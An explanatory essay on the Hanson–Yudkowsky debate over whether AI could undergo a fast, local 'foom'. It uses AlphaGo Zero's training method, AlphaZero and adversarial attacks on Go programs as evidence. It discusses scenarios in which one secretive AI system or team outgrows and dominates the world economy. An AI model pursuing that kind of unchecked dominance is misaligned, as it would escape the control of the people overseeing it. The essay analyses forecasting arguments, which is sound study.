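# AlphaGo Zero and the foom debate: whether AI gains must be slow, domain-specific and dependent on a market

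## What Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about

Since 2008, Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, have publicly debated how advanced artificial intelligence would arrive. Yudkowsky thinks a single AI system could quickly become more capable than the rest of the world combined. Hanson expects abilities to rise across the whole economy, with no one system far ahead. The dispute is known as the AI-foom debate because they use "foom", an onomatopoeia, for the sudden take-off that Yudkowsky expects.

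Hanson and Yudkowsky held their main exchange in late 2008 on Overcoming Bias, a blog they both wrote for at the time. They answered each other's posts over several weeks, and Carl Shulman and James Miller added guest posts. In June 2011 they debated in person at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm. MIRI later collected the posts and a transcript of the debate in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). The book also includes Yudkowsky's technical report *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, which restates his case in terms of the returns a mind gets from using its intelligence to improve itself.

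The argument resumed in October 2017, when DeepMind, an AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company, described AlphaGo Zero. The program had learned the board game Go without studying human games. Yudkowsky (2017) counted it as evidence for his side in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*. Hanson replied within days that it was very little evidence either way.

### Soon, fast and local

In *Recursive Self-Improvement* (1 December 2008), Yudkowsky wrote that he expected a fast, local increase in capability at some point in the development of AI. "Fast" meant "weeks or hours rather than years or decades". "Foom" meant a system far smarter than anything else around, able to quickly produce technology that would take humans decades.

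In *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky (2008) allowed that a foom lasting two years would still be fast enough for his argument. Hanson objected that if the AI became visible after one year, the world might have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that they were still talking about a local foom, and that keeping a project secure for two years is difficult but hardly unheard of. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives Yudkowsky's range for a foom as a few hours to a few years, depending on when one starts counting.

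People often confuse three questions: how soon powerful AI will arrive, how fast its abilities will grow after that, and how local that growth will be. CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter from a French centre for AI safety, separates the first two as "timelines" and "takeoff speed". Growth is local when one system or team pulls far ahead of everyone else, and global when the whole economy speeds up together. Growth would be very fast but global if every firm's output doubled each month, and slow but local if one laboratory took thirty years to outgrow all its rivals.

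In 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky had fairly similar views on how soon machine intelligence would arrive. Hanson listed the points on which they seemed to agree (reprinted in Hanson and Yudkowsky): machine intelligence would be a development of almost unprecedented impact and risk, it would more likely than not appear within a century, and some people should already be working out how to make it "friendly". They differed modestly about the route, since Hanson thought researchers would probably copy a human brain into software before anyone wrote an intelligent program by hand.

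They also agreed that growth could be very fast. Hanson reads the past as a series of growth modes, each much faster than the last: animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million, farming about 10,000 and industry about 200. He estimated from the spacing and size of these jumps that the next mode would take a few years at most to arrive and would then double the economy every week to a month. An economy growing by 3.5 per cent a year takes about twenty years to double, while one that doubles every month is about four thousand times larger after a year. In 2017 Hanson repeated that an economy based on AI could grow faster than today's, but he doubted that one small system could outgrow everything else.

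Hanson put the chance below 1 per cent that a single hand-coded AI would go, suddenly and without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He took Yudkowsky to put it above 10 per cent. Neither man derived his estimate from a model.

Hanson and Yudkowsky roughly agreed on what makes a winner's lead large or small. Hanson listed more than a dozen factors that apply to any race between competitors, whether they make lawnmowers or minds. A lead grows when earlier wins help a competitor win again, and when quality depends on a few crucial choices (he called such design "lumpy"). It shrinks when information leaks and others copy the best design, and when competitors need inputs from one another, because the suppliers then gain along with the winner. Yudkowsky accepted every factor but added one that he thought decisive, "recursivity", which is the speed at which a competitor's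 output becomes a resource for its next round of improvement.

### The company that improves its own tools

Hanson opened the exchange on 12 November 2008 with a thought experiment about a company. Tools help people improve other tools, and sometimes the help runs in a circle, as when a steel mill supplies a machine shop that builds better equipment for the mill. When such circles are short and the help is strong, all the tools involved can improve very quickly. Hanson called these episodes storms. Most die out, and by his count no more than three in human history lasted long enough to change the world economy's growth rate much.

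Hanson imagined a firm, UberTool Corp, asking a venture capitalist for millions. The firm has found a set of tools that it believes can improve one another to a fantastic degree. It plans to sell a few minor patents but keep the main improvements to itself and use them to make its own toolmakers more productive. It will stay in seclusion until its costs are low enough to let it enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that the firm had even a tiny chance of success.

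Yudkowsky first answered that the firm would have to be doing something on the scale of the invention of animal brains, human brains, farming or industry, though he thought farming was too low a standard.

Hanson's example was Douglas Engelbart, the American engineer who invented the computer mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools for human thought, which his team would use while developing them. In 1968 he showed a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco a mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, years before most of them used such tools. He understood better than almost anyone what computers could do for the people who build computers, and he had a skilled team and years to work. Yet the tools did not make the team radically productive, even at improving the tools themselves. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s,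 and the team dispersed.

Hanson thought that most tools need thousands of small insights besides the few large ones, and that the small ones usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users. So he did not think Engelbart had missed some vital idea, and he guessed that it would have made little difference if Engelbart had traveled through time to see a demonstration of modern software. He then asked Yudkowsky why a small team of AI minds is a reasonable worry if UberTool is not.

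Yudkowsky replied on 26 November in *Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive*. He agreed that Engelbart would have failed if he had tried to be UberTool, but gave a different reason. The mouse made people more productive, but it did little to help them produce the next gain in productivity. For example, if Engelbart overestimated tenfold how much of a writer's labour goes into struggling with the typewriter, an expected gain of 20 per cent would shrink to 2 per cent, because the hard part of writing is finding good sentences and arguments, which happens in the brain, and a mouse can't redesign that.

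The size of the team also matters. A firm that creates only 1 per cent of the technical progress it uses gains half a per cent overall from a 50 per cent improvement in its own methods.

Under Yudkowsky's earlier post *Recursion, Magic*, Hanson had asked whether an office worker with modern computers was really only 10 per cent more productive than one with the tools of 1950. Yudkowsky answered that office productivity was the wrong figure to look at. He made a comparison with an optimising compiler, a program that translates human-written code into efficient machine instructions. When programmers run the compiler on its own code, it may become 50 per cent faster. A second run brings no further gain, because the faster compiler is no better at finding improvements.

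Both men would expect Engelbart to fail, so his failure doesn't show which of them is right. They disagree about what he would have needed to succeed. Hanson thought he needed a far larger community. The computing industry eventually supplied one, and its growth was global: engineers now design chips on computers that earlier chips made possible, and the gains went to thousands of firms and billions of users. Yudkowsky thought Engelbart needed a tool that is itself a mind and can take over more and more of the thinking that the outside world does. He wrote that as long as the work has to pass through human engineers, a small firm cannot pull far ahead of a world with a thousand times as many of them.

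### Brains as the precedent

Yudkowsky thought that Hanson had picked the wrong sort of event to compare with AI. He asked what distinguished Engelbart from the two successful takeovers of the world. By these he meant the first molecule that copied itself, from which all life descends, and the human brain, not farming or industry. The molecule had nothing to trade improvements with, since nothing else on Earth was improving.

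In Yudkowsky's dialogue *Surprised by Brains*, a Believer and a Skeptic discuss what these new organs might achieve. The Skeptic argues that brains can't build complicated machinery because they have no access to ribosomes, the parts of a cell that assemble proteins. The Believer can only reply that brains will think of a way, and the Skeptic objects that this treats them as "magic fairy dust". Humans did find ways to make things without ribosomes, and quickly by the standards of evolution. Yudkowsky noted elsewhere that natural selection needs millions of years to produce a complex new design, while a programmer can design a machine with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon.

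Hanson did not dispute that some transitions had been very unequal. Early life seems to have wiped out every trace of its rivals. But farming and industry produced much smaller gaps between winners and losers, which he thought was mainly because people could see what their neighbours were doing and copy it. He expected information to keep leaking in this way. He also found that the jumps in growth rates that came with humans, farming and industry were similar in size, so he saw no reason to set the human brain apart from farming and industry.

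Hanson and Yudkowsky chose different precedents because they used different methods. Hanson took his concepts from the study of innovation and economic growth because economists had tested them on many cases over decades. Yudkowsky distrusted a trend once its cause had changed. For example, human engineers thinking at human speed produced Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, so he would not project it unchanged into a period when machines a million times faster do the engineering. In such cases he used what he called the weak inside view, which means reasoning about causes and accepting loose conclusions ("things should speed up here") without figures. Hanson complained that these ideas were Yudkowsky's own and that few others had tested them. But Hanson also saw a 25 to 50 percent chance that his own series would not continue roughly as before.

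*Hard Takeoff* (Yudkowsky, 2008) loosely concludes that AI self-improvement should either peter out or run away. Money grows linearly if it earns a fixed sum each year, but exponentially if the earnings are reinvested. An AI that improves its own means of improvement is like the reinvested money, except that its rate of return may also change. Yudkowsky thought it unlikely that returns would diminish at just the rate needed for gradual improvement on a human timescale. He did not estimate the rate, and said he did not believe anyone could calculate the course of such an event in advance.

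### Architecture, content and scope

The terms architecture, content and scope recur in the dispute. Architecture is the general design of a mind or program, meaning how it learns and searches rather than what it has learned. A baby can learn Japanese as readily as Norwegian because its way of learning works on whatever language the people around it speak. Content is what a system or a society has accumulated, including knowledge, skills and special-purpose parts. A plumber who has worked in one town for thirty years and knows which pipes its builders used in each decade has content that a cleverer newcomer lacks. Scope is the range of tasks a system can do. An office clerk is worse at long division than a pocket calculator but has wider scope, because the clerk can also answer the telephone and calm customers.

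Yudkowsky thinks intelligence is mostly architecture. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, he wrote that it consists in being able to learn lots of things, not in knowing lots of things. He cited Cyc, a project begun in the 1980s to enter common-sense facts into a computer by hand, as the opposite of what AI needs. Hanson, who titled one of his posts "I Heart Cyc", thinks intelligence depends mostly on content, which takes many people a long time to build up and which clever design alone can't supply. He also considers how broad a machine's skill is before being impressed by it, because a system that could beat the rest of the world would have to do so across a range of tasks about as broad as the world economy.

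By 2017 Yudkowsky had summarized Hanson's view as three properties that AI progress would have, even in machines with whatever makes humans so general, which Yudkowsky called the human "special sauce". Progress would be slow. It would be domain-specific, so a program that had mastered chemistry would need a lot of new work before it was useful in law. It would also need constant supplies from a market ecology, in which many firms develop and trade the components, data and knowledge that any one AI system uses.

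Yudkowsky gave his account of Hanson's position "as I recall and as I understood", and the word "slow" in it could mislead. Hanson's future economy might double every month, but he expects any one system to rise slowly relative to everyone else. The sections below discuss the three properties separately because one can hold without the others. For example, AI could improve quickly and in every field at once while still depending on thousands of suppliers. Growth would then be fast and general but not local.

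## What AlphaGo Zero did, and what it was given

In 2017 Yudkowsky compared these three properties with AlphaGo Zero. The strength of the example as evidence depends on how much the program learned for itself and how much DeepMind's engineers built into it.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a 19 by 19 grid. They capture each other's stones by occupying every empty point next to them, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. A player often has hundreds of legal moves, so no program can check every line of play to the end.

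DeepMind's first AlphaGo programs each had two neural networks. One was first trained to predict the moves of strong human players, and the other estimated who would win. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which training changes to bring the outputs closer to some target. In March 2016 a version called AlphaGo Lee beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one.

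*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (*Nature*, October 2017), described AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo that started from random moves and learned only by playing against itself. This method, called self-play, is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward rather than from examples of the right answer.

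### From board to move

The network's input is a stack of 17 grids, each the size of the board. Eight grids mark the current player's stones in the present position and the seven before it, and eight more do the same for the opponent. The last grid records whether black or white is to play. The network needs the history because Go forbids repeating a position, and the current stones alone don't show whether a move would do that.

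The network computes two outputs from this input. The first, p, is a list of 362 probabilities, one for each point on the board and one for passing. The second, v, is a number between −1 and 1 that estimates the result for the player whose turn it is, where −1 means a certain loss, 0 an even game and 1 a certain win.

The program doesn't simply play the move with the highest probability. It first runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations one after another and keeps a record of how each turned out. During training the program ran 1,600 of these explorations, called simulations, before every move, which took about 0.4 seconds. At each position along the way, a simulation follows the move with the highest sum Q + U. Q is the average result of that move so far. U is a bonus for moves that the network rates highly but that the search has seldom tried:

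$$U = c_{\text{puct}} \cdot P \cdot \frac{\sqrt{\text{visits to all moves here}}}{1 + \text{visits to this move}}$$

P is the network's probability for the move, and the constant sets how widely the search explores. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the program includes the resulting v in the average for each move that led there. Earlier versions also used rollouts, which are fast, rough games played to the end from such positions, but AlphaGo Zero uses only v.

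Suppose, with invented numbers, that a position has three possible moves, A, B and C, and the network gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. After 16 simulations the search has tried A ten times, B five times and C once, with average results of 0, 0.3 and −0.2. If the constant is 1, the bonus is 0.6 × 4/11 = 0.22 for A, 0.3 × 4/6 = 0.20 for B and 0.1 × 4/2 = 0.20 for C. Adding the averages gives scores of 0.22, 0.50 and 0.00, so the next simulation tries B, which has the highest. If that simulation ends in a position worth 0.6 to the same player, B's average rises from 0.30 to 0.35.

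By the end of the 1,600 simulations, A might have 320 visits, B 1,200 and C 80. Dividing by the total gives search probabilities, written π, of 0.20, 0.75 and 0.05. The network had favoured A, but the search shifted the choice to B. For the first 30 moves of a training game, the program picks each move at random according to its search probabilities, to produce varied positions. After that it plays the most visited move.

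### Learning from its own games

The program plays both sides until the game ends and then scores it by the rules. Every position from the game becomes a training example with two targets. The search probabilities π are the target for p. The target for v is the result z, which is 1 if the player to move in that position went on to win and −1 if that player lost. Training adjusts the weights to reduce a "loss", a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from their targets:

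$$l = (z - v)^2 - \pi^{\top}\log p + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term is the squared error in predicting the winner. If the player in the example goes on to win, it is (1 − 0.1)², or 0.81. The second term compares the network's move probabilities with those from the search. It is the sum of each search probability times the logarithm of the network's probability for the same move, with the sign reversed. In the example it comes to 1.12, and it would fall to its minimum, 0.69, if p matched π exactly. The third term penalises large weights, which makes the network less likely to fit chance features of the games it trained on. Here θ stands for all the network's weights and c is a small constant (0.0001).

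One training step slightly lowers the average loss over 2,048 positions. The next time the network evaluates the example position, it might give B a probability of 0.31 and the position a value of 0.11. The search then starts from slightly better estimates, so it finds slightly better moves, which become the next targets. Yudkowsky compared this to "capability amplification", the AI researcher Paul Christiano's idea of training a system to do immediately what previously took it extra computation.

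The loop works only if the search is stronger than the network on its own, and in Go it is much stronger. Silver and colleagues measured strength on the Elo scale, where a player who leads by 200 points wins about three games in four. The final network reached 3,055 points when it played its most probable move without searching, and 5,185 with the search.

DeepMind also checked each new network before letting it produce training data. After every 1,000 training steps, the new network played 400 games against the best one so far and replaced it only if it won more than 55 per cent of them. The best network then produced the next 25,000 training games.

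### Two runs and their results

DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero twice, each time from random play. The first run lasted about three days and produced 4.9 million games. After 36 hours the program was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, which had taken several months to train. After 72 hours it won all 100 games against the exact version that had beaten Lee Sedol, under the same two-hour time limits as in his match.

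The second run used a network about twice as deep and lasted about 40 days and 29 million games. The resulting program beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. Master had beaten top professionals 60–0 in online games in January 2017. The ratings below come from a separate tournament played at five seconds a move. A TPU (tensor processing unit) is a chip that Google designed for neural networks, and a GPU is a graphics chip that researchers also use for them.

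| Program | Started from human games | Hardware during play | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan (2015) | yes | 176 GPUs | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee (2016) | yes | 48 TPUs | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master (2017) | yes | 4 TPUs | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40-day run | no | 4 TPUs | 5,185 |

Master had the same network design, training method and search algorithm as AlphaGo Zero, but it was first trained on human games and kept the handcrafted features and rollouts of AlphaGo Lee. It was rated 1,119 points above AlphaGo Lee, and AlphaGo Zero was rated 327 points above Master. So most of the improvement since the match against Lee Sedol was possible without giving up human knowledge.

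Silver and colleagues also trained a network of AlphaGo Zero's design to imitate human moves, using amateur games from an online Go server. It predicted professionals' moves 54.3 per cent of the time, against 49.0 per cent for the self-taught network from the three-day run. But the self-taught program beat the imitating one within the first 24 hours of training. Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017) quoted the computer scientist Satinder Singh's conclusion that reinforcement learning can do much better than methods that rely on human expertise. The experiment supports him for methods that only imitate humans, but Master, which combined human games with self-play, came much closer to AlphaGo Zero's strength.

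Network design also made a large difference. The researchers trained four networks on the same 2 million self-play games, so that only the design varied. Replacing AlphaGo Lee's type of network with a residual network, a newer design from image recognition, added more than 600 Elo points. Using one network instead of two to suggest moves and predict results added about 600 more.

The program learned some things in a different order from people. After three hours it chased captures greedily, much like a human beginner, and by 19 hours its play took into account territory and which groups of stones could survive. It rediscovered corner sequences that professionals use, and later favored variations that no one had known. But it learned ladders, long chains of forced captures that people learn in their first lessons, only much later in training.

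### Four chips for play, many more for training

Yudkowsky's summary of the program is imprecise in several places. He wrote that it "uses 4 TPUs", which is true of the finished program when it plays a match. In training, DeepMind used 64 GPUs and 19 servers just to adjust the network's weights, and the self-play games needed far more computing. If a game lasts about 200 moves at 0.4 seconds each, playing 4.9 million games one at a time would take more than 12 years, so DeepMind would have had to run about 1,500 at once to finish in three days.

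Yudkowsky also described "one neural net that selects moves", but the search makes the final choice of move. The network still predicts who will win, as the second network in earlier versions did, and without rollouts the search relies mainly on that prediction to judge positions. The search and the rules of Go are ordinary code that people wrote, so the program was not "built entirely out of neural nets".

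The summary also conflates two training runs. AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee after three days of training, but the version that beat Master, and so became the strongest, had trained for forty days.

### What the engineers supplied

The claim that AlphaGo Zero learned without human knowledge has a precise meaning. Silver and colleagues listed the knowledge of Go that it did use, as the items someone would have to replace to teach the program another game. With their technical choices added, the human contribution looks like this:

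- Engineers gave the program the exact rules, including the legal moves in every position. They also set a limit of 722 moves to a game.
- Because the rules were in code, the program had a perfect simulator. The search could work out the position after any sequence of moves without error and without having to play the moves in a real game.
- Every game ended in a clear win or loss. The engineers chose a scoring system made for computers (Tromp-Taylor), because the scoring rules that people use can be unclear when a game stops before the players have settled their borders.
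- The network's design came from image recognition and matched the board's grid. The engineers also used the fact that a Go position keeps its meaning when one rotates or reflects it, so each position gave eight training examples.
- DeepMind tuned the settings of the search automatically, using a network from a preliminary run, and tuned them again for the 40-day run.
- Google supplied the computing power.

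*AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis 2017), the announcement of the program, describes what DeepMind removed. The program no longer studied thousands of amateur and professional games, and its only input was the stones on the board, without the extra features that engineers had computed for earlier versions. The engineers also removed the hand-written rules of thumb that had guided the search. For example, all previous programs had a rule against filling one's own "eyes", the enclosed empty points that keep a group of stones alive. AlphaGo Zero had no such rule and had to learn to avoid the mistake.

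AlphaGo Zero was still given knowledge about the form of the game, but no advice on how to play it well. That is a real change from the earlier programs, but few problems outside games come with an exact simulator and an undisputed winner. Silver and colleagues wrote that their approach applies most directly to games in which both players see everything and one side's gain is the other's loss. When Yudkowsky posted his essay on the forum LessWrong, a commenter named Zvi similarly noted that Go has a fixed set of possible moves, no chance, no hidden information and a well-defined victory, and that a player can safely assume the opponent is an expert. That assumption can fail in a card game such as poker, and Zvi wondered whether a program trained only against itself would be vulnerable to strategies it had learned not to use.

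### AlphaZero: the same method on chess and shogi

Zvi also asked why DeepMind had not tried the method on chess. Another commenter doubted that it would work well there, because a chess program can tell much about who is ahead by counting the pieces and can handle the tactics with a fast search. In December 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess in which players can return captured pieces to the board as their own.

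AlphaZero's method differs little from AlphaGo Zero's. It predicts the expected result rather than the chance of winning, because chess games can end in a draw. It does not use rotated or reflected positions, because pawns move in only one direction. It also updates a single network continually, without test matches against the previous best. DeepMind used the same network design and almost all the same settings for the three games.

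Silver, Hubert and colleagues published the final account in *Science* a year later. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* reported matches against the strongest specialised programs. In chess, AlphaZero played 1,000 games against Stockfish, the 2016 computer champion, winning 155, losing 6 and drawing the rest. In shogi, it won 91.2 per cent of its games against Elmo, the 2017 computer champion. In Go, it won 61 per cent of its games against the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days. It first overtook Stockfish after four hours of training and Elmo after two.

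During those hours, DeepMind used 5,000 TPUs to generate the self-play games and 16 newer ones to train the network. In chess the program played 44 million games in nine hours. The matches were also hard to make even, because AlphaZero ran on four TPUs and Stockfish, which cannot use such chips, ran on 44 ordinary processor cores. After the 2017 results, the sceptical commenter on LessWrong estimated that AlphaZero had about 5,000 times as much raw processing power, and that a Stockfish sped up by that much might have scored slightly better against the ordinary Stockfish than AlphaZero did. Silver and colleagues later reported that AlphaZero still beat Stockfish when given a tenth of its opponent's thinking time. That makes the hardware explanation less convincing but doesn't rule it out, since by the commenter's estimate AlphaZero would still have had about 500 times as much processing.

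*Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, credits AlphaZero as the first program to show that one design could be both general and strong, in a field where most programs had been built for a single game. The method was general, but DeepMind trained a separate network from random weights for each game, so the chess network's 44 million games did nothing for the shogi network. Engineers also had to write out each game's rules and design the network's input, which took 17 grids for Go, 119 for chess and 362 for shogi.

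### Strategies that self-play missed

Go programs trained by self-play can be far beyond human level in ordinary games and still lack something that amateurs learn easily, which leaves gaps that a weak player can exploit. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent solely to beat KataGo, a free program that other developers built on the AlphaZero method. The opponent won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength, yet it lost to human amateurs. It lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, which KataGo failed to defend until too late. A Go expert among the researchers learned the trick from the game records and, without a computer's help, won over 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tried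 three defences, including a different type of network, and newly trained attackers beat each of them. They suspect that self-play itself causes the weakness, because a program whose only opponent plays exactly as it does may rarely meet the positions that expose its mistakes.

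## Yudkowsky's argument and Hanson's reply, premise by premise

AlphaGo Zero can play Go and nothing else, and Yudkowsky did not pretend otherwise. He conceded that humans do something that makes them far more general than the program. But he thought this made its success harder for Hanson to explain. If Hanson expects slow, domain-specific and market-fed progress even from machines with the human special sauce, Yudkowsky wrote, then what we see from machines without it "should not look like this". The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

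1. If Hanson is right, even an AI with the special sauce gains ability slowly, one domain at a time, and with constant inputs from a big market.
2. An AI without the special sauce should show these three traits at least as strongly.
3. AlphaGo Zero lacks the special sauce and shows none of the three traits.
4. So AlphaGo Zero is evidence against Hanson's view.

Yudkowsky had expected a foom mainly because he thought AI would design better AI. But he thought the debate could start to settle before anyone built such a system, because a simpler program like AlphaGo Zero can already show how fast gains come and how much a general algorithm can do.

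### What Hanson had claimed

The first premise fits Hanson's view only in part. The word "slow" fits worst, because he expected an AI-based economy to grow very fast. He did write in his reply that AI research, averaged over all domains, had advanced slowly, and that at past rates human-level AI might take centuries. But that is an estimate of how long people will need to build human-level AI, while the premise is about how quickly the AI would improve once it existed.

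"Domain-specific" is closer to Hanson's view. In *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a September 2019 interview by AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, he argued that most of the value in any set of tools lies in the more specific ones, and he expected intelligence to be no different. A commenter on his 2017 reply explained this kind of view with a toolbox. Each tool does a narrow job, such as driving screws, and building a wardrobe takes several of them. A better screwdriver would also help with shelves and fences, so one innovation can raise ability in several domains, though not in all.

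The part about the market is a fair account of Hanson's view. Writing about an earlier version of AlphaGo, he said that if human-level AI follows the usual pattern of software, a great many teams in many firms will build it and share a lot, and none will be very far ahead.

Hanson's older writing also gives some support to Yudkowsky's reading. A comment under *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a review of the debate's predictions written about fifteen years after the debate began, quotes a Hanson post praising Cyc. In that post, Hanson took a lesson from Douglas Lenat, who wrote EURISKO, a program that invented its own rules of thumb, before starting Cyc. Lenat's view, which Hanson called reasonable, was that architecture is overrated, that AI programs learned slowly mainly because they knew so little, and that researchers were too comfortable starting every project from scratch.

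Lenat was talking about the AI programs of his day, which were all far narrower in scope than an economy. AlphaGo Zero started from scratch and finished stronger than the version that began with human games. So Hanson had endorsed at least one general remark about AI programs that doesn't fit AlphaGo Zero. In Hanson's defence, Lenat wanted a program to have enough knowledge to read and ask questions, and Go requires neither. By 2011 Hanson also allowed that Lenat might have collected the wrong content or stored it in the wrong format.

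### What AlphaGo Zero shows

Premise 3 is most convincing on speed. Yudkowsky says Go programs went in only two years from never having come close to beating a professional to being so far beyond human players that the developers were hardly bothering any more. He thought this looked like a foom even though no AI had improved itself, and he attributed it to a better, simpler architecture. DeepMind had also discarded centuries of human Go knowledge, including the standard corner sequences and what experts teach children, and the program got better.

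Yudkowsky compared the three days of training with the centuries people took to learn the game. A LessWrong commenter tried to quantify this by counting games. Someone who plays two games a day for sixty years plays about 44,000 games, and 120 million such players would play about five trillion. AlphaGo Zero needed about five million, so by this count it was a million times more efficient than human civilisation. Two other commenters objected that the number of games hardly matters for people, who learn mostly by solving problems and analysing games with others.

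AlphaGo Zero needed far more games than a human player does. Its five million games amount to more than a hundred lifetimes of play, while a professional becomes strong within part of one lifetime, though with the help of teachers and books. AlphaGo Zero learned in three days because computers could play so many games at once, not because it learned more from each game than a person does. The commenter who made the estimate thought that a version needing only 44,000 games would be a real cause for worry.

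AlphaGo Zero is weaker evidence for Yudkowsky on the other two traits, domain specificity and dependence on a market. The finished program only plays Go, though Yudkowsky's point was that very little of the work that went into it was special to Go. He suggested that nobody else could simply build the same thing either because Google's chips were not generally available or because DeepMind was unusually good at using existing ideas such as residual networks. Neither reason involves a supplier of Go components, but residual networks were a published idea, so DeepMind did take something from the wider research community.

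### Why a narrow program may not count

Premise 2 is the weakest of the three because the tasks it compares are different. It is plausible at first because the special sauce ought to help, so a machine without it should do no better at the same task. But suppose someone claims that even a large construction firm needs twenty years to build a town, and a carpenter with none of the firm's machines then builds a shed in a weekend. The carpenter's speed is no evidence about how fast the firm can build a town, because the carpenter built only a shed.

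Hanson had limited his claim to broad systems before AlphaGo Zero existed, so he didn't invent the limit to explain away its results. When Yudkowsky cited the earlier AlphaGo as support, Hanson compared firms with nations. A firm can do well with a small secret team, and a single innovation can make a big difference to one product. A nation would hurt itself badly if it stopped sharing ideas with other nations, and it grows much more steadily than a firm because it combines the work of so many teams. He thought a Go program had about the scope of an ordinary software product, while human-level AI would have the scope of a nation.

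Another problem with the premise is that Hanson and Yudkowsky disagree about what the special sauce is. Yudkowsky thinks humans have a better design for thinking. Hanson told AI Impacts that the key difference from other apes was the ability to support cultural evolution by watching what others do, copying it and passing it on. If he is right, an AI without the special sauce can't learn from a culture, so it can't depend on one. A pocket calculator, for example, doesn't need other people's knowledge because it can do so little with it. Taking the special sauce away could therefore make an AI less dependent on outside inputs, which is the opposite of what premise 2 assumes. One LessWrong commenter's objection, that a general AI would have to learn most of what it knows from human testimony, is consistent with this.

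Yudkowsky's argument is stronger when it addresses Hanson's reasons for expecting slow progress, which were that ability depends on accumulated knowledge and on special-purpose parts. If those reasons apply within each domain, then Go was a fair test, because it had as rich a store of accumulated knowledge as any game. In a later LessWrong discussion, a defender of Yudkowsky restated the argument in similar terms, listing things that might have prevented a local foom: humans might have been near the limit of possible ability, there might have been no simple algorithms that work on many problems, AI might have had to absorb human culture as laboriously as people do, and general intelligence might have been a bundle of narrow modules. The defender thought AlphaGo and its successors were evidence against these possibilities, to the extent that anything can be learned from a board game.

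Hanson also had an answer to this version of the argument, which no longer needs premise 2. He accepted that architecture can matter a lot in a simple tool built for a specific task, but thought it matters much less in systems that combine many tools, where most of the work goes into complex detail. So both men could have expected a good design to win at Go, but they would disagree about how much design matters in a program that had to run a hospital.

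### One more simple tool

Hanson placed AlphaGo Zero in a long line of simple, general tools that beat people at particular tasks, and gave sorting and linear regression as examples. A sorting program puts a million names in order faster than any clerk, and it works equally well on invoices. Linear regression predicts a quantity, such as the price of a house, as a weighted sum of others, such as its floor area and age. It finds the weights that best fit past sales, which nobody could do by eye. Both methods are simple and useful in many fields, but neither brought human-level AI much closer.

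Hanson wrote that AlphaGo Zero either is a new simple tool or is built from one, and that its developers deserve praise for it. But in his experience of software, people solve most problems with complicated combinations of simple tools, and their main difficulty is managing the complication. If researchers had N simple tools before October 2017, they now had N+1. He had claimed that simple tools would not be enough, not that researchers had already found them all, so finding another one didn't contradict him.

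Hanson also described what would have to be true for a foom to follow. With enough good tools, a few obvious combinations of them might do nearly every job in the economy at a human level. If the last missing tool was powerful enough, the team that found it might then gain an enormous advantage over everyone else. Hanson disagreed with this picture but granted that neither it nor his own view could easily be proven wrong.

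Hanson thought the best evidence would come from the complexity of systems that already have broad abilities, and the human brain is arguably one of them. A commenter replied that a single evolved example shows only how much complexity is sufficient. The brain may be far more complicated than general intelligence requires, just as a bird is more complicated than a glider. That seems right, so even a full description of the brain might not settle the matter in Hanson's favour. But if the brain turned out to be very simple, that would be strong evidence for Yudkowsky.

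### How much one event can show

Several commenters felt that Hanson had gone from "weak evidence" to "no evidence" without justification. The usual way to measure the strength of evidence is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of an event if one view is true divided by its probability if the other is. Bayes' theorem gives the effect on the odds:

$$\frac{P(Y \mid E)}{P(H \mid E)} = \frac{P(Y)}{P(H)} \times \frac{P(E \mid Y)}{P(E \mid H)}$$

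Neither Yudkowsky nor Hanson gave figures, so the following ones are only illustrative. Suppose someone initially gave Yudkowsky's view a probability of 20 per cent and Hanson's 80, or odds of 1 to 4. Suppose also that a program like AlphaGo Zero had a 30 per cent chance of appearing by 2017 if Yudkowsky was right and a 20 per cent chance if Hanson was. The likelihood ratio is then 1.5, so AlphaGo Zero's arrival changes the odds to 1.5 to 4 and raises the probability of Yudkowsky's view to 27 per cent. If the chance under Hanson's view was only 5 per cent, the ratio is 6 and the probability rises to 60 per cent.

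The argument over premise 2 is about that last figure. People who think Hanson's view covers only very broad systems have little reason to put it much below 30 per cent, and for them AlphaGo Zero changes almost nothing, but people who think he meant AI programs in general will put it much lower.

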